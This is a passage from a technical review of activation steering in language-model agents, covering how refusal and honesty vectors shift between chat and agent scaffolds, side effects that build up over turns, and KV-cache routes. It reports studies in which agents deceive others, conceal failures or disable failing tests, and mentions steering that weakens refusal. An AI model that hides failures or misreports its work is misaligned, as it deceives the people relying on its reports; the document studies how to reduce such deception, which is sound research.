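| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63% | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62% | −886 (−945 to −806) |
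| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99% | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) |

Pinto also tested vectors that weaken refusal. Where the fits were valid, the half-effect dose was again lower in the agent.

The raw shifts are not comparable between models because each model has its own scale. Gemma's shift of 886 and Qwen2.5-7B's shift of 12.4 are almost equal as shares of each model's chat dose. Dividing each coefficient by the length of the model's typical chat activation removes much of this difference. Across all valid cases, it reduced the spread in chat midpoints from 479-fold to 22-fold.

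Between chat and the agent, the curves shifted sideways more than they changed in height. Their upper levels agreed to within 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sideways shift fitted the data better than a change in height, with the same number of parameters, in all five cases tested. After Pinto removed the coefficients above a validity limit, this held in four of the five. The steepness also changed in three of the five cases, so a sideways shift does not fully describe the difference between the chat and agent curves.

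The direction of each shift is more certain than its size. Pinto repeated the analysis in 56 ways, and at least 93% of these analyses agreed on the direction in every valid case. The estimated size varied by up to a factor of three depending on the type of curve. The direction is doubtful for Llama, the only model with an upward shift, because its interval includes zero (−0.03 to 1.59) under a stricter rule that excludes the highest coefficients. However, upward shifts may be more common than one in four, because the validity checks were more likely to exclude a model whose agent midpoint lay at a high coefficient.

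Suppose an engineer wants half of the full steering effect and tunes Qwen2.5-7B in chat, arriving at a coefficient of 33. The agent needs only 20.6 for half the effect, so 33 is 1.6 times the right coefficient and oversteers it. The same procedure on Llama would understeer the agent, because the coefficient chosen in chat is only 83% of what the agent needs for half the effect.

The harm from setting a coefficient 1.6 times too high depends on how close the model already is to incoherence. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models towards values such as security in multi-turn conversations. With one vector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the coefficient from 3 to 5, or about 1.7 times, reduced coherence from 90.3 to 11.6. At a coefficient of 4, coherence was 28.5 with that vector, but 91.0 when steering the same model towards the opposing value.

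In Pinto's valid cases, the half-effect dose was nearly always clearly below the coefficient at which half of the outputs became incoherent. This is some evidence that the half-effect dose is safe, but it doesn't establish that 1.6 times that dose is. The agents also followed the scaffold's format less reliably as the coefficient rose. These failures matter for tool use, and Pinto's validity check does not detect them.

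### A false midpoint from collapsed output

OLMo-2-7B appeared to have the largest upward shift relative to its chat dose. Its fitted half-effect dose rose from 16.7 in chat to 37.1 in the agent, and the interval for the difference was narrow (18.9 to 21.8). Pinto excluded this result because the agent's output had collapsed.

At a coefficient of 30, the measured effect on the agent was 0.995, almost the maximum, but only 23% of its outputs were coherent. At 43, the measured effect was −0.005 and only 1% of outputs were coherent. The fitted curve therefore decreased as the coefficient rose, with its midpoint between these two values. A half-effect dose should mark where the vector starts to work, but this midpoint marked where refusal disappeared along with readable text.

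The calculation also gave too much weight to the worst point, at a coefficient of 43. Points with less uncertainty counted for more in the fit. Only two of the 200 agent outputs at that coefficient were coherent, too few to calculate an uncertainty, so the program assigned the point the smallest uncertainty it allowed. The interval was narrow because it reflected only how much the estimate varied between sets of requests, not whether an S-shaped curve suited the data.

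A simpler method is to find where the observed effect first crosses one half. For OLMo, this method gave a shift of −3.6 instead of +20.4. Pinto does not accept either number, because most of the data at high coefficients came from broken text.

A validity check that Pinto had fixed in advance caught the error. It finds the highest coefficient at which the real vector still separates chat from agent behaviour by more than random vectors of the same norm do, and rejects any midpoint above it. The check rejected two of the eight pairs of curves, the only two in which the fitted midpoint and the simpler method disagreed about the direction of the shift.

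At a coefficient of 30, OLMo looked almost perfectly steered, although more than three quarters of its outputs were useless. A study of honesty could make the same mistake if it discarded incoherent answers before scoring the rest. An agent can't discard its failed steps this way.

Some behaviours don't follow an S-shaped curve. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns among five traits related to how independently a model acts. Stronger steering for autonomy and deference was more effective, up to a sudden collapse. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while strong steering produced a new, stable pattern of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's usual tendency to ask the user, without producing a new behaviour to replace it. A half-effect dose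 usefully summarises the first pattern below the point of collapse, but not the other two.

### Explanations that did not fit

Pinto tested three simple explanations for the shifts by measuring the models' activations. Llama provides the clearest test, because all three predict a lower half-effect dose in the agent, but the measured dose was higher.

| Explanation | What differed in Llama's agent condition | Predicted agent dose, as share of chat |
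|---|---|---|
| Activation length | Activations about 11% shorter | 89% |
| Baseline alignment | State started closer to the refusal direction | 60% |
| Delivered dose | Each unit moved the activations 19% further | 84% |
| Measured result | – | 121% |

The first explanation is that the residual stream's activation vectors have a different length in the agent than in chat. A shorter vector needs a smaller steering vector to rotate it by the same angle, and activations were 9–14% shorter in the agent in all five cases tested. That would lower the half-effect dose by a similar percentage, which is too little to explain Qwen2.5-7B's fall of 37% and does not explain why Llama's dose rose.

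Baseline alignment concerns where the model starts. If the unsteered state already points partly towards refusal, it needs less of a push. Let c₀ be the cosine of the angle between the unsteered state and the vector, and let g be the length of the push divided by the length of the state. After steering, the cosine is

(c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

For Llama, c₀ was −0.328 in chat and −0.175 in the agent. Steering the state to a right angle with the refusal vector, where the cosine is zero, therefore takes a push of 0.328 state lengths in chat but only 0.175 in the agent. The agent was harder to steer towards refusal, although the smaller push should have made it easier.

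Pinto rejected this explanation because it failed in three of five cases, the threshold set in advance for rejection. The test also measured alignment only at the last token of the prompt, although the vector acted at every token. Baseline alignment could still contribute to the shift in some models.

The third possibility is that a coefficient of 1 moves the activations by different amounts in the two conditions. In Llama, it moved them 19% further in the agent. Correcting for this more than doubles the upward shift, from 1.01 to 2.14. This test covered only three cases from two models, at one coefficient each.

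Because a vector built from chat prompts may suit chat better, Pinto built a second vector on one model from prompts inside the agent scaffold. The half-effect dose was still lower in the agent than in chat, and when the vector pushed towards refusal, the shift was even larger than with the chat vector. Pinto re-encoded the whole transcript at every turn, so reuse of the KV cache between turns could not have caused the shifts.

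Context might also change how much steering a model needs by making the behaviour more or less likely from the start. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this with a simple sum:

log-odds of the behaviour = b + evidence from the context + a·α

Here b is a constant and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The behaviour becomes more likely than its alternative when the sum passes zero, so context that favours the behaviour lowers the coefficient needed. When the researchers varied the number of examples in the prompt and the strength of steering, the predicted and observed crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. An agent scaffold is also context, so it could have the same effect. But in *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto's prediction of T from differences in the models' baseline behaviour failed on new data.

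The cause remains unknown. Pinto designed an experiment to edit the scaffold's format without changing the task information, but cancelled it because a preliminary test could not reliably rank the edits.

### A forecast that failed

If a quick measurement could predict the shift, engineers could adjust a chat coefficient without running a full sweep in the agent. Pinto tried to predict the shift from how strongly a small push along the vector changed the model's next-token probabilities. The predictions ranked the first four models correctly, but a random ranking of four models would also be correct one time in 24.

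Before running Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded a prediction that the model's half-effect dose would be higher in the agent than in chat, and that this would be the largest upward shift relative to activation length. The fitted formula predicted a rise of 56, but the dose fell by 886. Pinto reports the predictor as refuted, so finding the shift in a new model still requires measuring both the chat and agent curves.

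### What carries over to honesty vectors

These results are a good reason not to assume that an honesty coefficient has the same effect in an agent scaffold as in chat, but they don't show whether to raise or lower it. If an agent scaffold shifted Llama-3.3-70B's honesty curve as far as it shifted Qwen2.5-7B's refusal curve, Herbster and colleagues' fixed coefficient of 4 would affect honesty about as much as 6.4 does in chat. With a shift like Llama-3.1-8B's, it would have the effect of 3.3. Both figures are based on shifts in a different behaviour in much smaller models, so they only illustrate how wide the uncertainty is.

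A model can refuse a request as soon as it reads it, but an honest final report depends on everything the agent did during the episode. The scaffold could therefore shift the refusal and honesty curves by different amounts or in different directions.

A lower half-effect dose in the agent could be an advantage if the side effects still began at the same coefficient as in chat, because the engineer could get the same honesty with a smaller coefficient and less damage. If the side effects shifted by the same proportion, the trade-off would be the same at a lower coefficient. Pinto did not measure whether agents completed real tasks, so the results don't show which case applies to reasoning or tool use.

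Steer-to-target-projection might be less sensitive than fixed-coefficient steering to the move from chat to an agent, because its fixed target would cancel any shift caused by different starting projections. But Pinto found that starting alignment did not explain the shifts in refusal, so this method may still need recalibration.

There is some evidence that an honesty vector built from single answers can work in an agent. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) used Herbster and colleagues' vectors and this steering method on Qwen3.6-27B in a game with four agents. Only the steered agent knows which of four rooms is dangerous, and nobody tells it to deceive the others. At each step, it reads the state of the game and can send messages or write code to act. Honesty steering reduced deception to 0%. Silence about the danger counted as deception, so a broken agent could not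 have scored 0% by saying nothing.

Casey and colleagues tested strengths of 0, 12, 24 and 36, with 49 games at each. Herbster and colleagues chose the highest of these, 36, for the same model based on single answers. All of Casey and colleagues' tests took place inside the game, so they don't provide the chat curve needed to measure a shift in the half-effect dose.

An engineer can also build and test the vector in the agent setting. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, using Qwen3-14B on tasks modelled on Guo and colleagues' tests of concealed failure. They averaged the activations from the steps before an agent either admitted a problem or began to deceive, and used the difference between the honest and deceptive averages as the steering direction. A detector triggered steering only in runs that seemed likely to become deceptive. Steering turned 56% of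 the selected deceptive runs into honest ones.

A direction can also remain useful in a new setting even if its best strength changes. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), a vector for calling tools still worked on new tasks, interfaces and types of request. The researchers reset its strength for each new domain, using separate examples from that domain. In some other tests, including one on a benchmark of tool-using agents, they kept the strength fixed and the vector still worked. Recalibration may therefore be unnecessary in some settings, but an engineer can only find out by testing the vector in the agent.

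## How a steered step affects later steps

A steering vector can affect a later step of an agent episode by four routes. The software adds the vector again at every new token. Later tokens read earlier steered states from the KV cache. Text the model wrote under steering stays in its context. Tool replies add text that the vector did not influence. Depending on the route, damage might grow, stay steady or fade. The relevant experiments used vectors for doubt, refusal, personas and everyday concepts, mostly in single answers and conversations. They test the routes, but not with an honesty vector in a long agent episode.

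### The push at each new token

Suppose the software adds αv at layer 26 of 80, as in Herbster and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Even by step 50, a new token's state at that layer doesn't carry the pushes from earlier steps. Before the vector is added, that state depends only on the text so far and on what the lower layers compute from it, and steering doesn't change those computations. For a given text, the vector is added to the same state that an unsteered model would have, so the effect through this route should stay steady.

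The same structure limits how far steering can compound inside the model. A steered state at layer 26 changes what later tokens compute at layer 27, which changes what still later tokens compute at layer 28, and so on. After at most 54 such transfers, the change reaches the top layer, where it can only alter the choice of the next token. It can return to the lower layers only through the text. Steering several layers changes the state at more points, but the chain still ends at the top layer.

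A steered step can affect which later tokens gated steering changes, because the gate tests the state at the steered layer. If steering has made the text more honest, later tokens may already fall on the honest side of the test, and the gate will steer fewer of them. But the gate can't detect a disturbance that builds up only in the layers above the steered layer.

### Steered states in the cache

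An attention head gives a new token a weighted average of the values of earlier tokens:

output = Σ aᵢVᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the cached value of token i, and the attention weights aᵢ add up to 1. Suppose that steering shifts the value of every steered token by the same amount δ and leaves the weights alone. Then

output′ = Σ aᵢVᵢ + sδ

where s is the total weight on steered tokens. It can never exceed 1, so the shift has a ceiling however long the episode lasts.

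Under all-token steering, s is 1 from the start, and the effect is steady. Under response-token steering, s starts at zero and rises as the model writes, so the effect builds towards the ceiling. A long tool reply lowers s again, because the software does not steer the reply's tokens in this case. If attention were spread evenly, 500 steered tokens after a 2,000-token prompt would have a fifth of the attention weight. A tool reply of 7,500 tokens would reduce that to a twentieth.

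Real attention is uneven, and normalisation makes δ vary between tokens, but some evidence supports this account. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how refusal vectors act in three models. The most important connections ran through attention values and other components, and almost none ran through queries or keys. The part of the vector that passes through a head's values also pointed in the same direction whatever the input.

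Steering can still change which tokens the model attends to. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the new token's query. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows that steering the queries can draw attention away from tokens that a task depends on, which lowers performance.

The damage from such a change could grow with the length of the context even if the steering strength stays the same. Suppose an agent needs one token, such as a line number, and that token's attention score is 10 points above all the others. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so with 100 other tokens in the context, the line number gets 99.5% of the weight, and still gets 98.8% if steering cuts its lead to 9 points. With 10,000 other tokens, the same cut lowers its weight from 69% to 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a coefficient that is harmless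 in a short test could make an agent misread a long file.

An experimenter can isolate the cache from the other routes by steering the model while it reads fixed text and then removing the vector. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this with Qwen-32B. The researchers steered layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first question and a preset answer, then switched steering off and asked whether anyone had injected a concept. The model could detect the injection even though the text was unchanged and steering was off, so the cached states must have carried the information. However, the steering was strong and covered a third of the model's layers, and the model's ability to detect it does not show that it made later writing worse.

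Stored states can also affect behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* used a vector for autonomy, which makes a model ask its user fewer questions. Steering all tokens reduced questions by 0.76 standard deviations, and steering only the prompt reduced them by 0.64. Steering only the generated tokens had no clear effect. The model in this study carries much of its history in a recurrent state, a running summary that each token updates, so the result may not transfer to models that rely entirely on a KV cache.

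### Text the model has already written

A model tends to continue in the way its text has begun, so the effects of steering can outlast the steering. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the last token of a prompt made a model write "Sorry" and then continue the refusal without further steering. This tendency could help keep an agent honest. If the agent admits at step 10 that a test failed, the admission is still in its context at step 50, where a false claim of success would contradict it. But any garbled text that steering produces also stays in the context, and a model that has repeated a phrase several times is likely to repeat it again.

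Models sometimes recover from bad text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. For example, Llama-3.3-70B started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and gave a better explanation. It corrected itself successfully in 3.8% of answers, even though the vector was still acting on every generated token. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the models never restarted an answer in 7,892 attempts.

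The researchers then gave the openings of these off-topic answers to the same model with steering off, so it read the same text without ongoing steering or steered states in its cache. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50%. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to prompt a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful. The experiment removed both the ongoing steering and the steered cache, so it doesn't show which is responsible.

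A second experiment kept steering on and varied the text that came before. A judge scored how relevant the steered continuations were to the question:

| Text before the steered continuation | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| None, but scoring the model's own text after it corrected itself | 54.5 |

On-topic text made the model more resistant to the steering vector and accounted for about half of the improvement after a self-correction. McKenzie and colleagues could not identify what caused the rest.

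An agent that has already taken many sound steps might therefore withstand some of steering's side effects, but it might also resist the honesty vector itself. Telling Llama to stop and refocus if it noticed it was going off-topic raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. An agent with similar standing instructions could resist steering more often. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models resist vectors related to honesty.

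### Tool replies and other new context

As an episode goes on, its context fills with text that may favour or oppose the steered behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* adds the push from steering to the evidence from this text. The evidence grows with the number of examples N, but each new example adds less than the last. If the examples oppose the behaviour, the sum becomes

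log-odds = b + aα − γNᵖ

where γ is the strength of the evidence and p is between 0 and 1. The push never weakens, but enough opposing examples will outweigh it. This happens at

N* = ((b + aα) / γ)^(1/p)

Suppose the constant terms b + aα come to 4, γ is 0.5 and p is 0.5. The opposing examples then outweigh the constant terms after 64 examples. Doubling the constant terms to 8 raises this number to 256. Steering would seem to fade, possibly quite suddenly, to anyone watching the agent, although the software was applying it exactly as before.

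For personas such as narcissism, the formula predicted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. The contexts held up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that matched the persona. Unlike those answers, a tool reply such as a directory listing is not an example of honesty or dishonesty, so under this formula it adds nothing and the effect of steering stays steady. The agent's own earlier false reports, or messages from a user who demands success, would be closer to opposing examples.

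### Build-up over 20 turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that the effects of steering clearly built up over conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts, such as textures or islands, and asked a fixed series of follow-up questions. They chose each steering method's settings using only the first turn, then tested the method in 30 conversations of 20 turns, with replies of at most 300 tokens.

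They compared the ordinary difference-of-means vector with their own version, which filters out directions that vary as much for other concepts as for the target. A judge model marked whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was at least somewhat fluent. The table compares averages over the first three and last three turns.

| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
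| No steering | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Prompting | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

The effect on the steered concept stayed steady with both vectors, as expected if the software adds the same vector at every token. The prompt, which the model received only once, lost a fifth of its effect. With the difference-of-means vector, however, fluency collapsed as the model fell into repetition loops, so side effects built up even though the intended effect stayed the same.

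Over a third of the replies steered with the difference-of-means vector were not fluent at the start, so later turns continued from bad text. Replies steered with the filtered vector were almost undamaged at the start, and their fluency fell much less, by 15 points. In a single-answer test, the filtered vector would have looked nearly free of side effects.

Xenos and colleagues report the decline with a persistent KV cache, but they did not repeat the conversations with clean states for the earlier turns, so the cache, the text or both could be responsible. The repetition loops suggest that the text played a large part.

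### Stability over 50 paragraphs

Vitenko found no such build-up with the vector that suppresses doubt in mathematical reasoning. Vitenko added the vector at every paragraph break while Qwen3-1.7B worked through 120 problems, with up to 6,144 tokens per answer, then counted how many paragraphs at each position in the answer opened with an expression of doubt.

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
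|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Paragraphs 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Paragraphs 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| Paragraphs 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Paragraphs 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| Paragraphs 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99–100% of detected doubt at every position. Paragraphs kept about the same length and did not become more repetitive, so there was no sign that damage was building up.

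A second test measured the cache's effect directly, with a slightly different version of the vector and harder questions. Vitenko took 789 steered answers, totaling 1.93 million tokens, and ran each one through the model again with the hook on and with it off. The text was identical in both runs, so any difference came from the activations. On tokens immediately after a steered break, the hook changed the probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. Their median ratio was 1.00, and for 99.1% of them the probability changed by less than 20%.

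The cached edits had little effect on 99.1% of tokens. The other 0.9% amounts to about 22 tokens in an average answer, and a single different token can sometimes change the course of a solution. Large effects through the cache were very rare, with only 30 of the 1.9 million tokens becoming more than ten times as likely.

### Does steering fewer tokens explain the difference?

Vitenko cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that editing the state at every token makes the output incoherent after a few turns, and suggests that the doubt vector may have avoided this because it acts on only 3–5% of tokens. This is plausible. A conversation with twenty replies of 300 tokens comes to 6,000 tokens, close to the limit for one of Vitenko's answers, so length alone does not explain the contrast with Xenos and colleagues. But Vitenko's hook acted about 36 times per answer, while steering every token of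 such a conversation takes thousands of edits.

Weaker individual edits can't explain the stability either. Vitenko added a vector equal in length to the activation, the highest strength Xenos and colleagues tried. According to the attention formula, if steered tokens receive 4% of the weight, the values shift only 4% as much as they would if every token were steered.

Sparse steering also protects the text, because the model chooses its words between paragraph breaks with almost no interference and can return to normal writing after each steered token. Steering every token leaves no such interval. The number of steered tokens could therefore affect later steps through the text as well as through the cache.

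The two experiments also differ in their models, vectors, tasks and measures of damage, so they do not prove that the number of steered tokens explains their different results. Applying Vitenko's comparison to transcripts with all-token steering would show whether the cached states from those transcripts change later probabilities much more. The 20-turn conversations are the closer parallel for an honesty vector, because researchers usually add one at every token, and their results are more worrying.

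### Editing the cache once

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, tried to avoid build-up by editing the cache a single time. Their method lets the model process the prompt normally, then changes the stored key and value of its last token at each layer:

K′ = K + c_K S_K

V′ = V + c_V S_V

S_K and S_V are the average differences in keys and values between two kinds of prompt, one with worked examples that include reasoning and one with only the answers. The coefficients c_K and c_V set the strength of the edit. After the edit, the model generates its answer without further intervention.

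A single edit changed whole answers. With it, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 297 tokens on average instead of 156, because it explained its reasoning at greater length. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3% with the edit, compared with 74.2% under ordinary activation steering. But Llama-3.1-8B did not improve on GSM8K, where it scored 75.8% with the edit and 76.3% without it.

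Belitsky and colleagues argue that ordinary steering compounds because each change spreads up through the layers and forward to later tokens, where it combines with new changes. Editing stored keys and values avoids this, they suggest, because no later layer processes them again. They offer this as an intuition and do not measure the compounding separately. When steering acts at a single layer, compounding through the cache is limited even without their edit. Their edit also does not prevent the model from building on the text it produces.

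Their method has the opposite problem in a long episode. The one edited token competes for attention with everything that follows, so its direct effect should fade as tool replies accumulate. The behaviour can persist if the first few sentences establish a pattern, as they probably do in step-by-step reasoning. But an honest final report comes after thousands of tokens of other work, and answers of about 300 tokens don't show whether a single edit would still influence it. An engineer could repeat the edit on the last prompt token before every step, which would still alter far fewer states than steering every token.

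### When re-encoding changes the history

Some agent software keeps the KV cache from one step to the next. Other software discards it and re-encodes the transcript, running the whole text through the model before each step. Re-encoding often reproduces the same states, so it does not reliably remove old steering.

A token's state depends on the tokens up to that point, the model's weights and any vectors the hook adds. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so later text cannot change its state. If the transcript is the same and the hook adds the same vector at the same tokens, each layer in turn produces the same output as before, so the recomputed keys and values equal the cached ones, apart from rounding errors.

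| What the software does at the next step | States of earlier tokens | Text of earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cache | Steered | Unchanged |
| Re-encodes with the same hook at the same tokens | Steered, same as in the cache | Unchanged |
| Re-encodes with a different coefficient | Steered at the new strength | Unchanged |
| Re-encodes with the hook off for earlier tokens | Clean | Unchanged |

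Pinto's agents re-encoded the transcript at every turn and applied the steering vector to every token, so the history they read was still fully steered. The results can therefore include any effect that steered states have on later tokens.

When steering applies only to response tokens, whether an agent's earlier replies stay steered depends on how its software handles the transcript. If the software sends the whole transcript back to the model, the earlier replies become part of the new prompt, and a hook that skips the prompt leaves them unsteered. If the software keeps a persistent cache, those replies keep their steered states. Two teams could therefore use the same vector, coefficient and rule about which tokens to steer, and still differ in whether their agents' earlier replies are steered. A study should report whether it keeps the cache and, if it doesn't, which earlier tokens the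 hook acts on.

Cleaning the history may also remove some of the benefit. In Herbster and colleagues' single-answer tests, steering both the prompt and the response produced much more honesty than steering the response alone, so re-encoding everything with the hook off could undo the gain from steering the prompt. Keeping the hook on for the instructions and off for the agent's past replies and tool results might preserve more of that gain, but this needs testing.

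Re-encoding would also let an experimenter separate the routes. The model would continue one transcript from a steered agent under four conditions, with the hook on or off for the past tokens and on or off for the new ones. Turning the hook off only for the past tokens shows how much the steered states contribute, and turning it off only for the new tokens shows the effect of continued steering. If the hook is off throughout and the agent still does worse than one with a clean transcript, the steered text is the cause.

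Cleaning the history before every step takes extra computation. If each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 50,000 tokens in total with a persistent cache, but 1,275,000 if it re-encodes the full transcript each time. Re-encoding each step once, right after it ends and with the steering hook off, gives the same clean history for about twice the computation of keeping the cache.

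## What multi-turn experiments have measured

Damage from steering can grow, stay steady or fade over an episode, so researchers have to measure it turn by turn. Most multi-turn tests fix the layer and coefficient before the first reply, then score every reply. The trait may weaken while the text stays sound, the trait may hold while the text degrades, or both may hold. Either of the first two outcomes can lower the scores, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the steering has faded. A higher coefficient might help if the trait has weakened, but would probably make degraded text worse.

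A score that combines concept and fluency doesn't show which of the two declined. The 20-turn test by Xenos and colleagues measured the share of replies that were both on concept and fluent. That share fell with a system prompt because the concept faded, and with a difference-of-means vector because the text degraded.

The conversation experiments cover honesty, compassion and everyday concepts. Only the honesty test used an honesty vector, and its conversations lasted five turns.

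### Counting repetition

Herbster and colleagues measured repetition in three ways, two of which use 4-grams, or runs of four consecutive words or tokens:

- Within-turn 4-gram repetition is the fraction of 4-grams in a reply that repeat within that reply.
- Cross-turn 4-gram repetition is the fraction of distinct 4-grams in a reply that also appeared in an earlier turn.
- The sentence reuse rate is the fraction of sentences that closely match a sentence from an earlier turn. A separate model converts each sentence into a vector, and a cosine similarity above 0.8 counts as a match.

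The two cross-turn measures rise even without steering, because each reply has more earlier text to match. Suppose a 4-gram has an independent 5% chance of appearing in any given earlier reply. The expected share of repeated 4-grams in reply n is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

Repetition across turns is 5% in the second reply, 19% in the fifth and 37% in the tenth, even though the model's writing habits have not changed. Only a comparison of steered and unsteered conversations at the same turn can show an effect of steering. Repetition within a turn doesn't have this bias, but longer replies still have more chances to repeat a phrase.

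Even an unsteered agent would score high on the cross-turn measures, because it has to reuse file paths, commands and the syntax of tool calls. Comparing a steered agent with an unsteered one would therefore matter even more than in chat.

### Five turns of questions about a failure

For the honesty test, Herbster and colleagues had two copies of Llama-3.3-70B talk to each other. The steered copy played an agent responsible for a failure with several parts and was instructed to admit as little as possible. The unsteered copy played a user who asked about one hidden part per turn and pressed harder whenever the agent minimised or omitted something. The 20 scenarios included well-known scandals, such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating, as well as publishing a live cloud access key and disabling failing tests. The researchers steered all tokens, using the layer and coefficients that had worked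 best in single answers.

With all three steering methods, honesty and coherence held over the five turns and closely matched those of an unsteered model instructed to be honest. Repetition was highest with fixed-coefficient steering, lower with steer-to-target-projection (StTP), and close to the unsteered model's level with steer-to-mirror-projection (StMP). Repetition within a turn stayed below 5% for all three methods, so the extra repetition was between replies.

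This is the most encouraging multi-turn result for honesty steering, but the user's persistence may have helped. In single answers, the same settings did much worse than instructions to be honest. A user who keeps asking gives the agent more chances to disclose a failure, and once the agent has admitted part of it, it may be less likely to deny the rest. When an agent works alone and then writes a report, usually nobody questions it at each step.

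The researchers also measured how far each reply's activations lay along the honesty direction. This distance stayed the same at every turn with a fixed coefficient. With the two gated methods, it stayed much closer to the honest baseline and converged towards it. This is consistent with the gated methods intervening less once the conversation is honest, which may explain why they caused less repetition.

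### Ten turns with a distressed user

The compassion test lasted twice as long, at 10 turns per conversation. In 40 conversations, one copy of Llama played an emotionally overwhelmed person, and the steered copy was instructed to be dismissive. Compassion again held with all three methods. Coherence held with StTP and StMP but declined over the 10 turns with a fixed coefficient. Repetition within a turn rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9 with the fixed coefficient, rose less with StTP, and stayed stable with StMP.

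Steering with a fixed coefficient therefore preserved the trait while the text degraded. The other two methods steered along the same direction, with the same kind of user and for the same number of turns, so neither the trait nor the length of the conversation can fully explain the degradation. The fixed coefficient probably degraded the text because it kept steering toward compassion when the text was already compassionate.

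It is harder to say why the honesty conversations did not show this decline. Their shorter length may not fully explain it. If repetition in the compassion test rose evenly, it had already reached about 10% by the fifth reply, twice the maximum in the honesty test. The subject may also matter, because each question about a failure brings up something new, whereas a distressed person may receive much the same comfort every time.

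Steering strength is another possible explanation, even though the fixed coefficient was lower for compassion (2) than for honesty (4), because the two vectors' coefficients are in different units. On Qwen3.6-27B, increasing the coefficient moved activations up to about 50 standard deviations along the honesty direction and about 100 along the compassion direction. If this displacement grew in proportion to the coefficient, the multi-turn settings for Qwen (5 for honesty and 3 for compassion) moved activations by about 50 and 60 standard deviations, so compassion steering was slightly stronger. The same may be true on Llama, but only a 10-turn honesty test would show whether the decline eventually appears with honesty steering too.

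### Twenty turns with everyday concepts

Xenos and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for their 20-turn test. They tested the difference-of-means vector, their own filtered vector and Linear-AcT. Linear-AcT shifts and scales each activation value at several layers so that its distribution matches the one found in text about the concept.

Dividing the share of replies that passed both tests by the share that were fluent gives the share of fluent replies that were on concept. This separates a weakening trait from degrading text. The percentages compare the first three turns with the last three:

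| Method | On concept and fluent | Fluent | On concept, among fluent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Difference of means | 36% → 10% | 65% → 13% | 55% → 77% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% → 37% | 83% → 76% | 63% → 49% |
| Filtered vector | 93% → 80% | 98% → 83% | 95% → 96% |

With the difference-of-means vector, few replies were still readable at the end, but those expressed the concept more often than readable replies had at the start. They may have come from the conversations where the vector worked best, but there is no sign that the steering weakened. The filtered vector also kept its effect but lost some fluency, while Linear-AcT lost a little of both. A vector built by representation engineering followed the same pattern as difference of means. Its fluency fell from 39% to 6% and its combined score from 15% to 2%.

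Vector quality is the best explanation for the contrast between the filtered vector and the difference of means, because the researchers added both vectors with the same code in the same conversations. In a separate experiment that supports this explanation, they built vectors from examples in which about 90% of the texts came from one group of topics, so a vector could pick up the topic along with the concept. This lowered an unfiltered vector's score by 46% and the filtered vector's by only 12%.

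The steering strength may also have contributed, because the researchers chose it using only the first turn, and it may have been too high for the next 19. With a weaker difference-of-means vector, the model might have stayed fluent for longer but expressed the concept less often.

Each training pair for Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector had the same topic on both sides, so the vector may contain less irrelevant material than an ordinary difference of means. That could be one reason why even fixed-coefficient steering held up for five turns. Another could be that their model was almost nine times as large.

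The scoring in the 20-turn test was lenient. The fluency judge scored each reply in isolation, so a reply that copied the previous one word for word could pass. After the first turn, the researchers also stopped scoring whether replies addressed the user's question. The filtered vector's final score of 80% is therefore an upper limit on the share of useful replies.

Its lead over the system prompt at the end is also uncertain. With 30 conversations per method, 80% and 71% correspond to about 72 and 64 of the last 90 replies, and replies from the same conversation are not independent. The drop in fluency from 65% to 13% is much too large to be due to chance.

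### When the trait itself weakens

Steering can also lose its effect on the trait even when it acts on every token. *DIAL* (2026) describes an adapter, a small trained network that reads an instruction in words and calculates a separate change to the activations at each token. The adapter learns from a combination of the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction in its prompt:

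p_α ∝ p_without^(1−α) · p_with^α

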